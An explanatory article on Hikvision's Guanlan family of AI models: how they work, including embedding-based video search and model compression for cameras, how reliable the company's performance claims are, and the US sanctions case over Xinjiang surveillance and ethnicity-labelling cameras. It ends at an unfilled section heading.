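# Hikvision's Guanlan AI models and the dispute over their use in surveillance

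## What Guanlan is and how it works

Guanlan (观澜) is the family of large AI models from Hikvision, a Chinese manufacturer best known for surveillance cameras. Some of the models process images, others text, sound, X-rays or radar signals. Hikvision adapts them to particular industries and builds smaller versions into cameras, video recorders, security gates and software. The name comes from the advice in the *Mencius*, a Confucian classic about 2,300 years old, that one must watch the waves when looking at water.

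Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology, the company's full name, was founded in 2001. It is based in Hangzhou, in eastern China, and has traded on the Shenzhen stock exchange since 2010. The state owns a large minority stake and effectively controls the company. Hikvision's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) names the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) as the "actual controller". In the summary of its next annual report, Hikvision (2026) lists three CETC bodies among its ten largest shareholders, with 37.28%, 2.71% and 1.97% of the shares, a total of just under 42%. Gong Hongjia, the largest private shareholder, holds 10.5%. Revenue in 2025 was 92.5 billion yuan, almost the same as in 2024, which Hikvision (2026) converts to $12.95 billion in its results announcement. The US government has restricted the company since 2019. Hikvision sells more than 30,000 kinds of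 product and describes its field as AIoT ("AI plus Internet of Things"), which means using AI software to analyse data from cameras and other connected sensors.

### From video analysis to large models

Hikvision set up its first algorithm team in 2006. The team worked on narrow questions, such as whether there was a person in the picture or a car had crossed a line, according to *海康，被AI改写* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost). In 2012 the company began research on deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on labelled examples, and in 2016 it put deep-learning algorithms into products across its range.

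According to Hikvision's annual report for 2023, *2023 年年度报告* (2024), the company started work on large-scale pretraining in 2021. Pretraining means training a model on very broad data before deciding which tasks it will perform. Engineers then adapt the model to many tasks, using far less data for each. Researchers call such a model a foundation model, while Hikvision uses the term "large-scale AI model".

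Hikvision presented Guanlan to investors on 21 October 2023, in a conference call on its third-quarter results. Huang Fanghong, then senior vice-president and board secretary, explained the name, structure and engineering, and the company published her answers in its record of the call, *杭州海康威视数字技术股份有限公司投资者关系活动记录表* (2023). She said that Hikvision had started early and spent heavily but had been cautious about disclosure until then. The annual report of April 2024 repeated the outline.

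Customers abroad heard of Guanlan about a year and a half after investors did. The trade site asmag carried the launch announcement by Hikvision (2025) on 4 May 2025, and International Security Journal's *Hikvision unveils its new Guanlan Large-Scale AI Models* describes the first products for export, a line of cameras and a line of video recorders. Hikvision's Chinese filings date Guanlan to 2023, but in a press release of 7 September 2026, Hikvision (2026) put the launch "over a year" earlier, which fits spring 2025 better than 2023. The 2023 date is correct for the Chinese market and the 2025 date for markets abroad.

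Hikvision launched hundreds of large-model products in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). 环球网's *WAIC 2026* (2026) reported that the total had passed a thousand hardware and software products by July 2026, when Hikvision released the 2026 edition of its Guanlan white paper at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

### Three tiers and many kinds of data

Hikvision arranges Guanlan in three tiers. The base models at the bottom each learn from a large amount of data, either of one kind or of several kinds at once. Engineers make the industry models in the middle tier by training a base model further on data from one sector, such as electricity, transport, finance or retail. The task models at the top each do one job in one kind of place, such as checking whether a worker on an assembly line has put in every screw.

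Hikvision has a commercial reason for the middle tier. Its market consists of many small, dissimilar jobs, and a separate development project for each customer would cost too much. Hikvision told investors that once it has met the needs of the leading firms in an industry, 80% or 90% of what the other firms want may be much the same. The variety of jobs also leads to a large number of task models. By June 2023, users had generated more than 80,000 models on a platform that Hikvision opened in 2018 so that customers could train algorithms for their own needs.

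When an investor asked on the 2023 call how Guanlan differed from Pangu, the model family of the telecoms company Huawei, Huang said that both had the same three levels and that she saw little fundamental difference. She said Hikvision's advantages were its sensors, its long contact with industrial customers, and its experience in fitting models onto small devices.

Guanlan has so many base models because Hikvision makes many kinds of sensors. Most other companies' large models learn from text, pictures and video on the internet. Hikvision also makes X-ray machines, radar, microphones and optical-fibre sensors, and it trains a base model for each because little of their output is online.

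| Base model | What it takes in | A use | Source for the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Camera images | Noticing swimmers in a reservoir | Hikvision |
| Language | Text | Supporting applications that join text to images | Hikvision |
| Multimodal | Images and text together | Searching footage by typed description | Hikvision's *Livre blanc sur la technologie* |
| X-ray | X-ray scans | Finding prohibited items at security checks | Hikvision |
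| Millimetre-wave | Short-wavelength radio reflections | Finding objects under clothing at a security gate | 钛媒体 |
| Audio | Machine sounds | Catching faulty parts in quality inspection | Hikvision |
| Fibre-optic | Vibrations along a glass fibre | Hearing a worn roller on a conveyor belt | 钛媒体 |

Hikvision's dedicated base model for millimetre-wave security gates works directly on the three-dimensional pattern of reflections that a gate records. 钛媒体 reported that the industry usually flattens this pattern into a two-dimensional picture and looks for objects there, which loses much of the information. For optical fibre, physicists know how light scatters, but modelling by hand what each disturbance does to the signal would take a very long time. Hikvision instead trains a model on large quantities of recorded signals and then adjusts it with a few samples from each new site.

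Hikvision had more modest aims for its language model. It wanted one mainly because a system that connects images with text needs a component that handles the text. Huang said the model was not, at that stage, an attempt at artificial general intelligence.

### From fixed labels to written instructions

A conventional detector finds only the things it was trained to find. To detect safety helmets, for instance, engineers collect pictures of them, mark the helmet in each one, and train a network until it finds helmets in new pictures. To add another label, they have to repeat the process, which takes several thousand labelled images and half a year of tuning, according to 钛媒体.

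The user gives a multimodal model its task as text at the moment of use. At the 2026 conference, Hikvision showed a camera with a list of such instructions, one of which was to raise an alarm if anyone was swimming in the reservoir. Three years earlier, Hikvision had described a camera for the same purpose to investors, but that camera recognised swimmers with an algorithm that engineers had derived from the vision model beforehand.

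Recognising how objects relate to each other matters as much as saving labour. Sun Ke, a Hikvision product manager, gave 钛媒体 the example of someone working at height in a safety harness. An older system outputs the labels "person", "helmet" and "harness", which are correct whether or not the worker has attached the harness properly. Site rules require the hook to be above the worker. A multimodal model can check the picture against that rule because it receives the rule as input.

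In the standard design for such a model, one network turns the picture into a series of lists of numbers, and a language model processes these lists together with the instruction's words to generate an answer. Hikvision has confirmed the inputs and outputs of its camera model, but the model's internal design may differ from the standard one.

### How text search works

Hikvision has disclosed more about AcuSeek, its product line for searching recorded video by typed description, than about any other part of Guanlan. Its main technical account of AcuSeek is an undated French white paper, *Livre blanc sur la technologie*. According to the paper, older recorders let users search by time, by event, or by the categories "person" and "vehicle", which had to be chosen before recording. With AcuSeek, a user can type "person pushing a wheelchair" even if nobody set up a category for wheelchairs.

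The method depends on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a picture or a text, and items with similar meanings get similar vectors. Two networks produce embeddings, an image encoder for pictures and a text encoder for words. Hikvision's page on how AcuSeek works shows both encoders trained on many pictures with matching descriptions, such as "Dog in the snow", and placing their results in a shared vector space. A photograph of a dog in snow should be close to that description in the space.

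The usual way to do this is contrastive training, which OpenAI made well known in 2021 with a model called CLIP. A batch of 1,000 pictures and their 1,000 captions has a million possible pairings, of which 1,000 are right. Training adjusts both encoders so that the right pairs score higher and the wrong ones lower, and repeats this over many batches. Hikvision does not state the training objective in its white paper, so contrastive training is only a likely guess.

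The system indexes video while the cameras record. It detects objects in the video stream, a model on the device computes an embedding for each, and the recorder stores the embeddings. If the initial detection misses an object, that object never enters the index, and users can't find it however they word the query.

When a user types a query, the text encoder turns it into a vector, and the system compares that vector with the stored ones by cosine similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and one computes it as

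cos(q, f) = (q · f) / (|q| |f|)

where q · f is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and |q| is the length of q. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but two are enough to show the calculation. Let the query be (0.6, 0.8), and let the index hold two frames, (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). All three vectors have length 1, so the division changes nothing.

- Frame (0.8, 0.6): 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96
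- Frame (1, 0): 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60

The frame at (0.8, 0.6) ranks higher. Hikvision gives 0.85 as the cut-off for a match, so this frame would appear in the results and the frame at (1, 0) would not. The cosine measure and the cut-off come from Hikvision, but the other numbers in this example are invented.

A cut-off of 0.85 is surprisingly high. In CLIP, a photograph and its correct caption often score only around 0.3, because pictures and texts tend to occupy separate regions of the shared space. Hikvision may rescale its scores or train its encoders differently. The white paper mentions an adaptive balancing of thresholds, which suggests that the cut-off is not always 0.85. Whatever the scale, a score measures how closely a picture and a description match, not the probability that the description is true. Raising the cut-off removes more wrong results but also leaves out more right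 ones.

AcuSeek stores its vectors in binary form to save space and time. The white paper gives neither the length of the vectors nor the coding scheme, but one bit per coordinate is a common technique. With that scheme, a vector of 512 coordinates would take 64 bytes, compared with 2,048 bytes at 32 bits per coordinate, so a million detected objects would need about 64 megabytes instead of two gigabytes. The system could then compare two vectors by counting the bits that differ. For vectors whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, the cosine equals 1 − 2h/d, where h is the number of differing coordinates and d is the total. With 512 coordinates, a score above 0.85 allows at most 38 differences.

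Binary coding discards detail, which is presumably one reason the search has another stage. After the quick pass on the device, which Hikvision says takes less than a second, a component called AcuSearch refines the results. It uses older vectors along with the time and place of each recording, and checks matches across cameras. A filter blocks queries that Hikvision forbids, such as those containing discriminatory terms, and the device logs every search.

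The same vectors have other uses. Users can search with a picture instead of typing a query, since pictures and texts share one space, and Hikvision also lists alarms that go off when a described person, object or event appears. Two-encoder models are known to have trouble with relations between words. They can confuse a red coat and black bag with a black coat and red bag, because one vector has to represent the whole description. The white paper contains no test for this weakness.

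Search requires less computing power than responding to written instructions. For a search, the device computes each embedding once and then only compares numbers, so a modest recorder can search a long stretch of footage. A camera that responds to written instructions has to run a generative model on the images repeatedly.

### Fitting a large model into a camera

Many of Hikvision's customers cannot send their video to a distant data centre. A production line may need an answer within milliseconds, and a remote work site may lack the bandwidth. Hikvision told investors that installing a very large model on the customer's premises is often unrealistic too. The company therefore runs models on edge devices, which are on-site cameras and recorders that do the computing themselves, and it named three ways to make models small enough.

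Pruning removes connections that contribute little to a neural network. The network consists largely of numerical weights, also called parameters, and many are so close to zero that removing them barely changes the output.

Quantisation stores each remaining weight with fewer bits. A full-precision weight uses 32 bits, while a 4-bit weight can have only 16 different values. If those values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Each rounding error is small, but there are billions of them, so engineers have to choose the spacing between values carefully to keep the model accurate.

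Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, using the probabilities the large model assigns to possible answers as well as the correct answers. A human would label a blurred picture just "scooter", while the large model might give 70% scooter, 25% bicycle and 5% pram. Those proportions indicate which things look alike. Hikvision uses the term "heterogeneous" distillation, which normally means the large and small models have different architectures. Small models of this kind run on ordinary dedicated chips, as Huang said when an investor asked about US controls on advanced processors.

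The clearest case so far is the camera from the 2026 conference. 钛媒体 reported that its multimodal model has 2 billion parameters, up from 0.3 billion in the previous year's version, and runs entirely inside the camera on a chip rated at 26 trillion operations a second (26 TOPS). Two billion parameters is large for a camera, though small for a model that handles language; OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. The weights alone would fill 8 gigabytes of memory at 32 bits per parameter, or 1 gigabyte at 4 bits.

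Memory bandwidth probably limits speed here more than computing power does. A model of this size needs roughly 4 billion operations to produce one token (a word or piece of a word), so a 26 TOPS chip could in theory produce about 6,500 tokens a second. But the chip also has to read every weight for each token. Assuming it can read 20 gigabytes a second, a 1-gigabyte model can produce at most 20 tokens a second. This helps explain why, according to the article, Hikvision specifies the balance of computing power and memory bandwidth in its camera chips to suit its own models.

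Besides compressing its models, Hikvision divides the work between machines. A small model on the device picks out images that might matter, and a larger one elsewhere checks them. Hikvision says that in one camera for supervising hazardous work, a wide-angle lens finds a target, a second lens zooms in on it, and a server reviews the captured picture to weed out false alarms. In the same filing, the company says it has halved the memory its large models need, but it doesn't name the models or say how much memory they needed before.

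### What Hikvision has not disclosed

The most obvious gap in these sources is the size of the base models. In its 2023 annual report, Hikvision says they have a large number of parameters and excellent performance, but gives no figure for either. The record of the investor call, the AcuSeek white paper and the summary of the 2025 annual report contain no parameter count for a base model. On its English page about Guanlan, Hikvision mentions "billions of parameters", but only in defining large AI models in general. The camera model has 2 billion parameters, but it was compressed from another model, which must be larger by an unknown factor.

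These documents also contain no scores on public benchmarks, the shared tests that would allow a comparison with other companies' models. The closest thing is a level 5 grade for model development from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Hikvision says Guanlan was the first in the industry to receive that grade, but it is weak evidence of how often a model correctly interprets camera footage. The company also describes the multimodal framework as its own design, which leaves open whether Hikvision trained the model from scratch or started from one published by someone else.

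Hikvision has described its training data differently to investors and in the white paper. To investors, it stressed data from its own sensors and from industry, in contrast to the internet material that other companies use. In the white paper, it writes that the training samples for AcuSeek come from large internet datasets, which it filters for quality. Both descriptions can be true if the base model learns from the internet and the industry models learn from sensor data, which would be normal practice. The industry data is more sensitive for a maker of surveillance equipment. Hikvision listed data cooperation with customers among its advantages, but it did not tell investors which customers take part, how much of their footage goes into training, or whether the people in that footage have any say.

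## Hikvision's case: what the models do and where they are used

Hikvision argues for Guanlan by pointing to results at customers' sites. On the 2023 investor call, Huang said business customers want a problem solved and don't much care whether software, hardware or an algorithm solves it. The full title of Hikvision's *Guanlan AI Applications* (2026) promises higher accuracy, lower cost and smarter interaction.

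Hikvision argues, roughly, that a camera system is far more useful with a model that can tell a person from a swaying branch or find a clip from a typed description. Without one, guards stop trusting cameras that raise the alarm for every passing cat, and nobody has time to watch weeks of recordings. Such a model also needs less retraining for each new job, so small customers can afford it. The company adds that its growth now comes mainly from industry and from abroad, and that the Chinese police account for a small part of its sales.

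### The share of revenue from the police

Hikvision divides its main business in China into three groups of customers: public bodies, larger enterprises, and small and medium-sized firms. Hikvision told investors that police and traffic police accounted for under 15% of revenue from this business in the third quarter of 2023, while enterprises accounted for nearly 45%.

The 2025 accounts show a similar balance. Hikvision took 12.9 billion yuan from public bodies, 17.1 billion from enterprises and 8.8 billion from smaller firms. Public bodies accounted for a third of the domestic main business and 14% of the company's total revenue. This breakdown does not separate the police from transport authorities, forest-fire services and other public customers, so the 2023 figure seems to be the latest for the police alone. If the police still accounted for 15% of the domestic main business, they would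 have paid about 5.8 billion yuan in 2025, or 6% of all revenue. In its 2024 report, Hikvision said that its overseas main business and its newer businesses, which include robotics, had together overtaken the domestic main business for the first time.

These numbers support the claim that Hikvision no longer depends on Chinese police budgets. They are weaker evidence of a deliberate move away from policing. Sales to public bodies were falling in 2023, which Hikvision attributed to tight government finances and slow projects. It also told investors that traditional security remained a very important use of its technology. Revenue figures show who paid for a camera, but someone else may use the footage. For example, a camera on a housing estate counts as a commercial sale even if the police later ask for its recordings. The 15% figure also excludes police forces abroad.

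### Cameras, search and storage

The main Guanlan product for guarding fences and boundaries is the DeepinViewX camera series. Hikvision's July 2025 launch announcement claimed 90% fewer false alarms than traditional AI cameras, 50% fewer repeated alarms and twice the detection range, up to 140 metres by day (Hikvision, 2025). 钛媒体 reported that the detection range rose from 30 metres to between 60 and 80, so one camera can cover ground that used to need two or three, saving the cost of putting up poles.

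Part of the extra range comes from better optics. Hikvision's brochure *DeepinViewX Cameras with Guanlan* describes a camera with three lenses, which cover distances up to about 30, 60 and 120 metres. The longest lens has roughly six times the focal length of the shortest, so it magnifies distant people about six times as much. An older algorithm would presumably also work at longer range with that lens, and Hikvision does not say how much of the gain is due to Guanlan.

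Hikvision sells road checkpoint cameras designed to detect drivers who aren't wearing a seatbelt or are holding a phone. Hikvision (2025) says that its traffic models reduce false detections of both by 75%. The models use self-attention, in which a network weighs each part of an image against the other parts. If a black seatbelt lies across a black jacket, the model can infer from the driver's posture and the visible pieces of belt that the belt is on. Hikvision also claims 60% fewer false alarms for fallen objects, pedestrians and stopped vehicles. Road operators can keep their existing cameras and add a server that runs the models.

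AcuSeek, the text search described earlier, seems to have sold well. 钛媒体 reported that Hikvision shipped more than 100,000 units in the first year, about half of them abroad. It comes in several kinds of recorder and server, for customers from small firms to large projects. In September 2025, Hikvision added AcuSeek to two software platforms, one for large organisations and one for small teams, and the second accepts typed or spoken queries in more than 30 languages (Hikvision, 2025). According to Hikvision (2025), investigations that used to take 45 minutes of manual review now take less than ten seconds with AcuSeek.

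A newer product, Guanlan Encoding, makes video files smaller. It first identifies people and vehicles, then keeps them sharp while compressing the background much harder, whereas ordinary compression treats all parts of a picture alike. As a result, some frames of a still scene shrink to a few dozen bytes. Hikvision (2026) puts the average storage saving at 30% to 50%. Existing equipment can play the files because they follow the common H.265 video standard.

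### Smaller customers

Hikvision bases its claim about affordability mostly on lower development costs. According to 钛媒体, large models have cut the data needed to develop an algorithm by 90% and the training time from half a year to a month. Installing one product, a box that runs workplace-safety checks, could take months and now takes a day. 钛媒体 concludes that smaller customers, whom the industry had given up on because of high entry costs, can now afford such a system.

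None of these figures is a price, but Hikvision says AcuSeek has no licence fee, which removes one recurring cost. However, its revenue from small and medium-sized firms in China fell by 26% in 2025. The fall does not refute the claim, because changes to sales channels and projects held back the domestic business that year, but there is no sign yet of a large increase in small buyers.

### Factories, mines and reservoirs

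Some of the most persuasive examples have little to do with security. The swimmer-detecting camera that Hikvision described to investors in 2023 monitors rivers and reservoirs where no one can keep watch all year. The company said the camera, combined with a spoken warning, has stopped a great deal of dangerous behaviour, but it gave no count. The screw-checking model for assembly lines shows workers which holes are still empty. The site asmag has published a *Product testing* article on a camera that helps prevent collisions involving factory robot arms.

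Steelworks and ports move material on conveyor belts, and one broken roller can stop a belt or cause an accident. Inspectors used to walk along the belt in dust and noise to look for faults. Hikvision instead lays an optical fibre that picks up the sound of the rollers over distances of up to tens of kilometres. 钛媒体 reported that the system produces about 70% fewer false alarms and that a steelmaker in Nanjing and the port of Zhenjiang have installed it. The forecast saving for these industries is tens of millions of yuan a year.

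Another device, which Hikvision developed with the state-owned China Energy group, measures coal quality with near-infrared light and X-rays. The usual chemical analysis takes at least 24 hours and uses a one-gram sample to represent a whole trainload. The device can examine up to 100 kilograms and gives a result in two minutes. More than 20 companies in the coal business use it, according to 钛媒体.

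Airports, customs posts, energy sites, museums and large public events have installed the millimetre-wave security gates. 钛媒体 wrote that the gate was the first of its kind to obtain the A3 certificate of China's civil aviation authorities, and that it is also certified to the standards of the European Civil Aviation Conference, an intergovernmental body. These certificates are stronger evidence than a manufacturer's own tests, but they apply only to the gates, and the article contains no detection scores.

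Some industrial uses also involve monitoring people. One example on the investor call was a chain of fruit shops whose owners worried that staff were not putting cash payments through the till. A vision model monitors how employees handle money and reports irregularities to the back office. The seatbelt, helmet and harness checks also monitor individuals, though for a safety purpose that most people would probably accept.

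### Police searches

Hikvision still counts the police among AcuSeek's intended users. 钛媒体 described two cases in July 2026. In the first, a local officer looking for a missing person used to go through footage frame by frame for hours or days. The officer can now type "person in a red jacket with a black backpack" and may get a result within ten seconds. In the second, traffic police in Jiangxi, a province in south-eastern China, found vans carrying schoolchildren without a licence by searching for a yellow van with several children.

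Both searches had purposes that are easy to defend, and they show the practical value of a system that can start a search without a name, face or number plate. But they are success stories in a largely admiring article, which does not say how many searches failed, how many other people in red jackets appeared in the results, or what the police did with those results.

Hikvision markets the same ability outside China. On its American product page, Hikvision says AcuSeek lets security and law-enforcement staff respond while an incident is still going on. In its June 2025 text for the American market, the company lists tracking suspicious individuals and "behavioral monitoring" among the uses, along with finding lost people. In the worldwide launch release, Hikvision (2025) suggests searching for a black SUV with round headlights to help an investigation, or for scooters on roads where they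 are banned. The police's share of Chinese sales has become small, but police work is still one of the main selling points of a flagship Guanlan product.

### How good the figures are

Nearly all the performance figures come from Hikvision or from people it does not name.

| Product | Claimed gain | Compared with | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepinViewX | 90% fewer false alarms | Conventional AI cameras | Laboratory test cited by Hikvision |
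| AcuSeek | 45 minutes cut to under 10 seconds | Manual review | "Early users", according to Hikvision |
| Checkpoint cameras | 75% fewer false detections | Traditional algorithms | Hikvision; baseline from asmag |
| Guanlan Encoding | 30–50% less storage | Conventional H.265 | Internal tests by Hikvision |
| Conveyor monitoring | About 70% fewer false reports | Not stated | 钛媒体, no tester named |

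The AcuSeek comparison favors the product. It uses the slowest alternative, watching 45 minutes of video, even though older recorders already had basic search filters. The ten seconds apparently cover only the search, and someone still has to look through the results.

The storage figures are the most informative, because Hikvision published results for individual scenes. The saving was 49% in a canteen over 24 hours, 42% at the entrance to an office park, 38% in a company lobby and only 18% in a busy shopping street. The average is 37%, which is within the advertised range, but the saving in the street is well below it. A city that films crowded streets should therefore expect a much smaller saving than a company that films an empty corridor at night. Hikvision gives no measure of picture quality in the release. If the model fails to recognise something important, it may treat it as background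 and blur it.

The 90% figure for false alarms needs the most care. Suppose one real intruder enters a site every night and the old cameras also raise 200 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

1 / (1 + 200) = 0.5%

If the new cameras raise 90% fewer false alarms and still catch the intruder, the share becomes

1 / (1 + 20) = 4.8%

At half a minute per alarm, a guard would spend about ten minutes a night on checks instead of 100, and would be less likely to give up before reaching the real one. Even so, 20 of the 21 alarms would be false.

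The calculation assumes that the new camera catches the intruder, but the 90% figure doesn't measure that. Over 100 such nights, a camera that caught 95 of the 100 intruders and a camera that caught only 70 could both cut false alarms from 20,000 to 2,000. The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to make a detector less sensitive. It then stops reacting to leaves and cats, but it may also miss a person crawling along a fence in the dark. To judge the camera, a buyer needs to know the share of real intrusions it misses, measured at the same settings as the false alarms.

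Hikvision does not provide this number. In the brochure, it lists missed alarms as a problem with ordinary cameras but gives a figure only for the reduction in false alarms. On its main Guanlan page, it promises fewer missed and false alarms but gives no figures. Hikvision rarely gives a figure for detection, but it says its audio model raises the detection rate for defective parts by 70%. It does not give the rate before or after. If the increase is relative, the older method must have found less than 59% of the defects, since 1.7 times anything higher would exceed 100%.

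It is also unclear which false alarms the 90% covers. *Perimeter Protection with Guanlan*, a trade-fair listing from HKTDC, applies it to alarms caused by animals, leaves or weather. If these caused 150 of the 200 false alarms in the example, a 90% cut would leave 15 of them plus the other 50. The guard would still get 65 false alarms a night, and 1.5% of all alarms would be real.

### Outside tests

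The trade magazine a&s China has tried several Guanlan products, and its sister site asmag published the results in English. Pao (2025), in *Product Testing*, reports that a perimeter camera installed near a river ignored wild cats, birds, falling leaves and plastic bags, detected people climbing over walls at night, and raised no false alarms. The article does not report how long the test lasted, how many intrusions the testers staged or whether the camera missed any. The article's figure of "more than 90 percent" is a listed product feature, not a measurement.

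The traffic test has similar gaps. *Product testing* (asmag.com editorial team, 2025) reported that an older algorithm wrongly flagged a belted driver in a black jacket and that Guanlan judged the same driver correctly. This shows the intended improvement in one case. The article repeats the 75% figure without a sample size, so it is not independent confirmation.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology gave Guanlan a level 5 grade in 2024, but this does not supply the missing information either. 钛媒体 does not explain what level 5 requires, and the category, "model development", suggests that the academy assessed how Hikvision builds its models.

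IPVM, an American trade publication that tests surveillance equipment, does not appear to have published a test of Guanlan, although its *Hikvision Overview* page lists more than 3,200 items about the company. There also seems to be no independent test by anyone else that counts both false alarms and missed intrusions over a substantial period.

In *Hikvision-Guanlan DeepinViewX camera*, an early 2026 thread on the forum of the retailer Use-IP, a customer called kruja described testing the camera on a street for a day. It was set to detect people crossing a virtual line 15 to 20 metres away and cars crossing a second line a few metres further out. It registered 87 people and 37 cars, and was not triggered by animals, headlights, rain or snow. It missed an ambulance van and a small breakdown truck. kruja found faults in how the camera and recorder shared settings and called the model unfinished,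 but would still have bought four.

The camera missed two of 39 vehicles, or 5%, but with so few vehicles the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. A day without false alarms is encouraging, but a camera that averaged three a day would still have none on about one day in 20. kruja did not say whether the camera missed any people, and the lines were well within the 30 metres that older cameras already cover.

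## The case for sanctions: Xinjiang, the US lists and their effect on Guanlan

Hikvision was already under US sanctions when it told investors about Guanlan. The US Commerce Department had put the company on its Entity List in October 2019 because of events in Xinjiang. This region in north-western China is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people. The authorities there have detained more than a million Uyghurs, according to Gizmodo, and the United Nations has said the crackdown may amount to crimes against humanity.

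### What the Entity List does

The US government gave its reasons in *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. The notice added 20 police bodies (the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau, 18 local bureaus and a police college) and eight technology companies, including Hikvision, its rival Dahua and the face-recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii.

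Officials wrote that the police were acting against US foreign policy interests and that the companies were enabling them to do so. They linked all 28 organizations to human rights abuses in China's "campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

The notice gives no further detail about Hikvision, such as a contract or a camera model, and the law did not require any. Officials need only reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that a company has been involved in such activities or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Hikvision replied that the decision had no factual basis and asked the government to reconsider.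 The notice has too little detail to test that claim, so the case for sanctions depends on evidence published elsewhere.

Under the listing, anyone who wants to send Hikvision an item subject to US export rules needs a licence. These rules cover American goods, software and technology, and some foreign products made with them. The agency refuses licences by default, but reviews a few categories case by case, such as gear that protects against chemical agents. The requirement applies whether Hikvision is the buyer, an intermediary or the final user, so shipping through another company does not avoid it.

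The licence requirement doesn't apply when Hikvision is the seller, so a shop that orders a Hikvision camera does not breach the Entity List rules. Other laws restrict some of those purchases.

### The police contracts

The best-documented part of the case is a set of five large video surveillance projects that Hikvision won from the Xinjiang police, which IPVM values at about $293 million in total. Hikvision does not deny that it had such contracts. The dispute is over what the systems were for and what the company knew. Hikvision commissioned a review of the five projects and later told the Shenzhen stock exchange that it had ended contracts with five local governments in the region.

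IPVM's white paper on Hikvision covers surveillance of mosques and detention camps, police command centres, and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). The IJOP is a policing system that combines data on Xinjiang's residents from checkpoints, cameras and officers' reports, and flags people for investigation. In 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the phone app that officers used with it and found that the system could flag people for lawful behaviour, such as using a lot of electricity or avoiding their neighbours. The group also traced the platform to a subsidiary of CETC, the state group that controls Hikvision. A shared owner is only weak evidence against Hikvision itself, since CETC has many subsidiaries.

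The Xinjiang Police Files, a large leak of data and documents from police bureaus in the region, provide a more direct link. IPVM analysed the files in 2022 and concluded that Hikvision cameras were deeply integrated into a programme for tracking and detaining Uyghurs and other ethnic groups, according to Axios' *Hikvision cameras help Xinjiang police ensnare Uyghurs* (2022).

During the crackdown in Xinjiang, Hikvision won projects designed for the police there. Together, the contracts and the files make it hard to argue that the company only sold general-purpose cameras that ended up in the region by chance. They do not directly show that its managers knew how officers would use the footage, or that a Hikvision camera led to a particular person's detention.

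Hikvision has always denied complicity in abuses (The Intercept, 2023). A representative told Reuters in August 2019 that the company took human rights "very seriously" and complied with local laws, but would not describe its compliance policy, according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023). Complying with local laws is a weak defence, because the local authorities are themselves accused of carrying out the abuses.

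### The Prosper review

Hikvision responded to the charges about the contracts mainly by hiring Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former United Nations war crimes prosecutor who later served as US ambassador-at-large for war crimes issues under George W. Bush. Axios' *Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs* (2023) dates the hiring to January 2019, while IPVM dates it to May, both before the Entity List decision. Prosper and his law firm, Arent Fox, examined the five police projects.

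Hikvision did not release the lawyers' report, but quoted one sentence from it in its 2020 environmental, social and governance report. In that sentence, the lawyers wrote that they did not find that Hikvision had entered the projects "with the intent to knowingly engage in human rights abuses", or that it had committed abuses knowingly or intentionally.

That finding concerns only the company's state of mind. The Commerce Department had accused Hikvision of enabling repression, which a supplier can do without intending to, so the lawyers' finding did not answer the charge even if it was correct.

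In April 2023, journalists reported on leaked recordings of Prosper that IPVM had obtained. Axios reported that the review found that contracts targeted Uyghurs. According to Gizmodo, Prosper expressed serious ethical concerns, and one contract for work in Moyu county in southern Xinjiang reportedly identified Uyghurs. Gizmodo concluded that Hikvision appeared to have known by 2020 that its equipment was used against Uyghurs as a group. Hikvision continued to reject the allegations.

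The recordings and the published sentence don't strictly contradict each other, because a contract can single out an ethnic group even if the company that signs it has no wish to harm anyone. But Hikvision published the most reassuring part of the review and left out the part about the contracts' wording, so the public summary is a poor guide to what the lawyers found. Hikvision could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing the whole report.

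### Cameras that label ethnicity

In 2019, IPVM found that Hikvision's Chinese website advertised a face-recognition camera as able to identify Uyghurs automatically. Hikvision promptly removed the listing and did not answer questions about it, according to IPVM's *Hikvision Hides Xinjiang R&D Activities*. The company has said elsewhere that it respects human rights and would ensure compliance in future.

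Chinese authorities had been asking suppliers for such functions. Healy (2021), an IPVM researcher, told the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, about a draft surveillance standard that called for face recognition to distinguish "Uyghur" from "Non-Uyghur". The authorities never published that draft. A similar national standard from 2017 called for systems to detect ethnicity and skin colour, without naming any groups. A police standard in Xinjiang called for a score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood that a person belonged to a given group. Hikvision was therefore supplying something the state wanted from the whole industry, which helps explain the feature but hardly excuses it.

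Hikvision said in 2022 that it had discontinued the software, according to Bitter Winter, a magazine that campaigns for religious freedom. In July 2023, IPVM reported on a $6 million Chinese government contract with Hikvision that required software to record whether a person belonged to an ethnic minority, with "unknown" and "non-minority" among the possible answers. IPVM described the contract as the latest of several cases in which Hikvision had offered such functions despite saying for years that it had stopped. The company did not respond when The China Project asked about its role in surveillance of Uyghurs.

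The product page shows that Hikvision advertised the feature, and the contract shows that a public body still required something like it in 2023. Neither shows how accurate the software was or what officers did with the labels. The reported field in the contract covers minorities in general, so headlines about "Uyghur tracking" go slightly beyond its wording, though in Xinjiang such a field would mostly pick out Uyghurs.

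Almost all of this evidence reached the public through IPVM, which also obtained the Prosper recordings and analysed the police files. Relying on one outlet is less of a problem here than it would be with anonymous testimony, because the evidence is largely documents from Hikvision and Chinese public bodies. In the cases described above, Hikvision could have offered proof if the documents were false, but it took the page down or stayed silent.

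### The exit from Xinjiang

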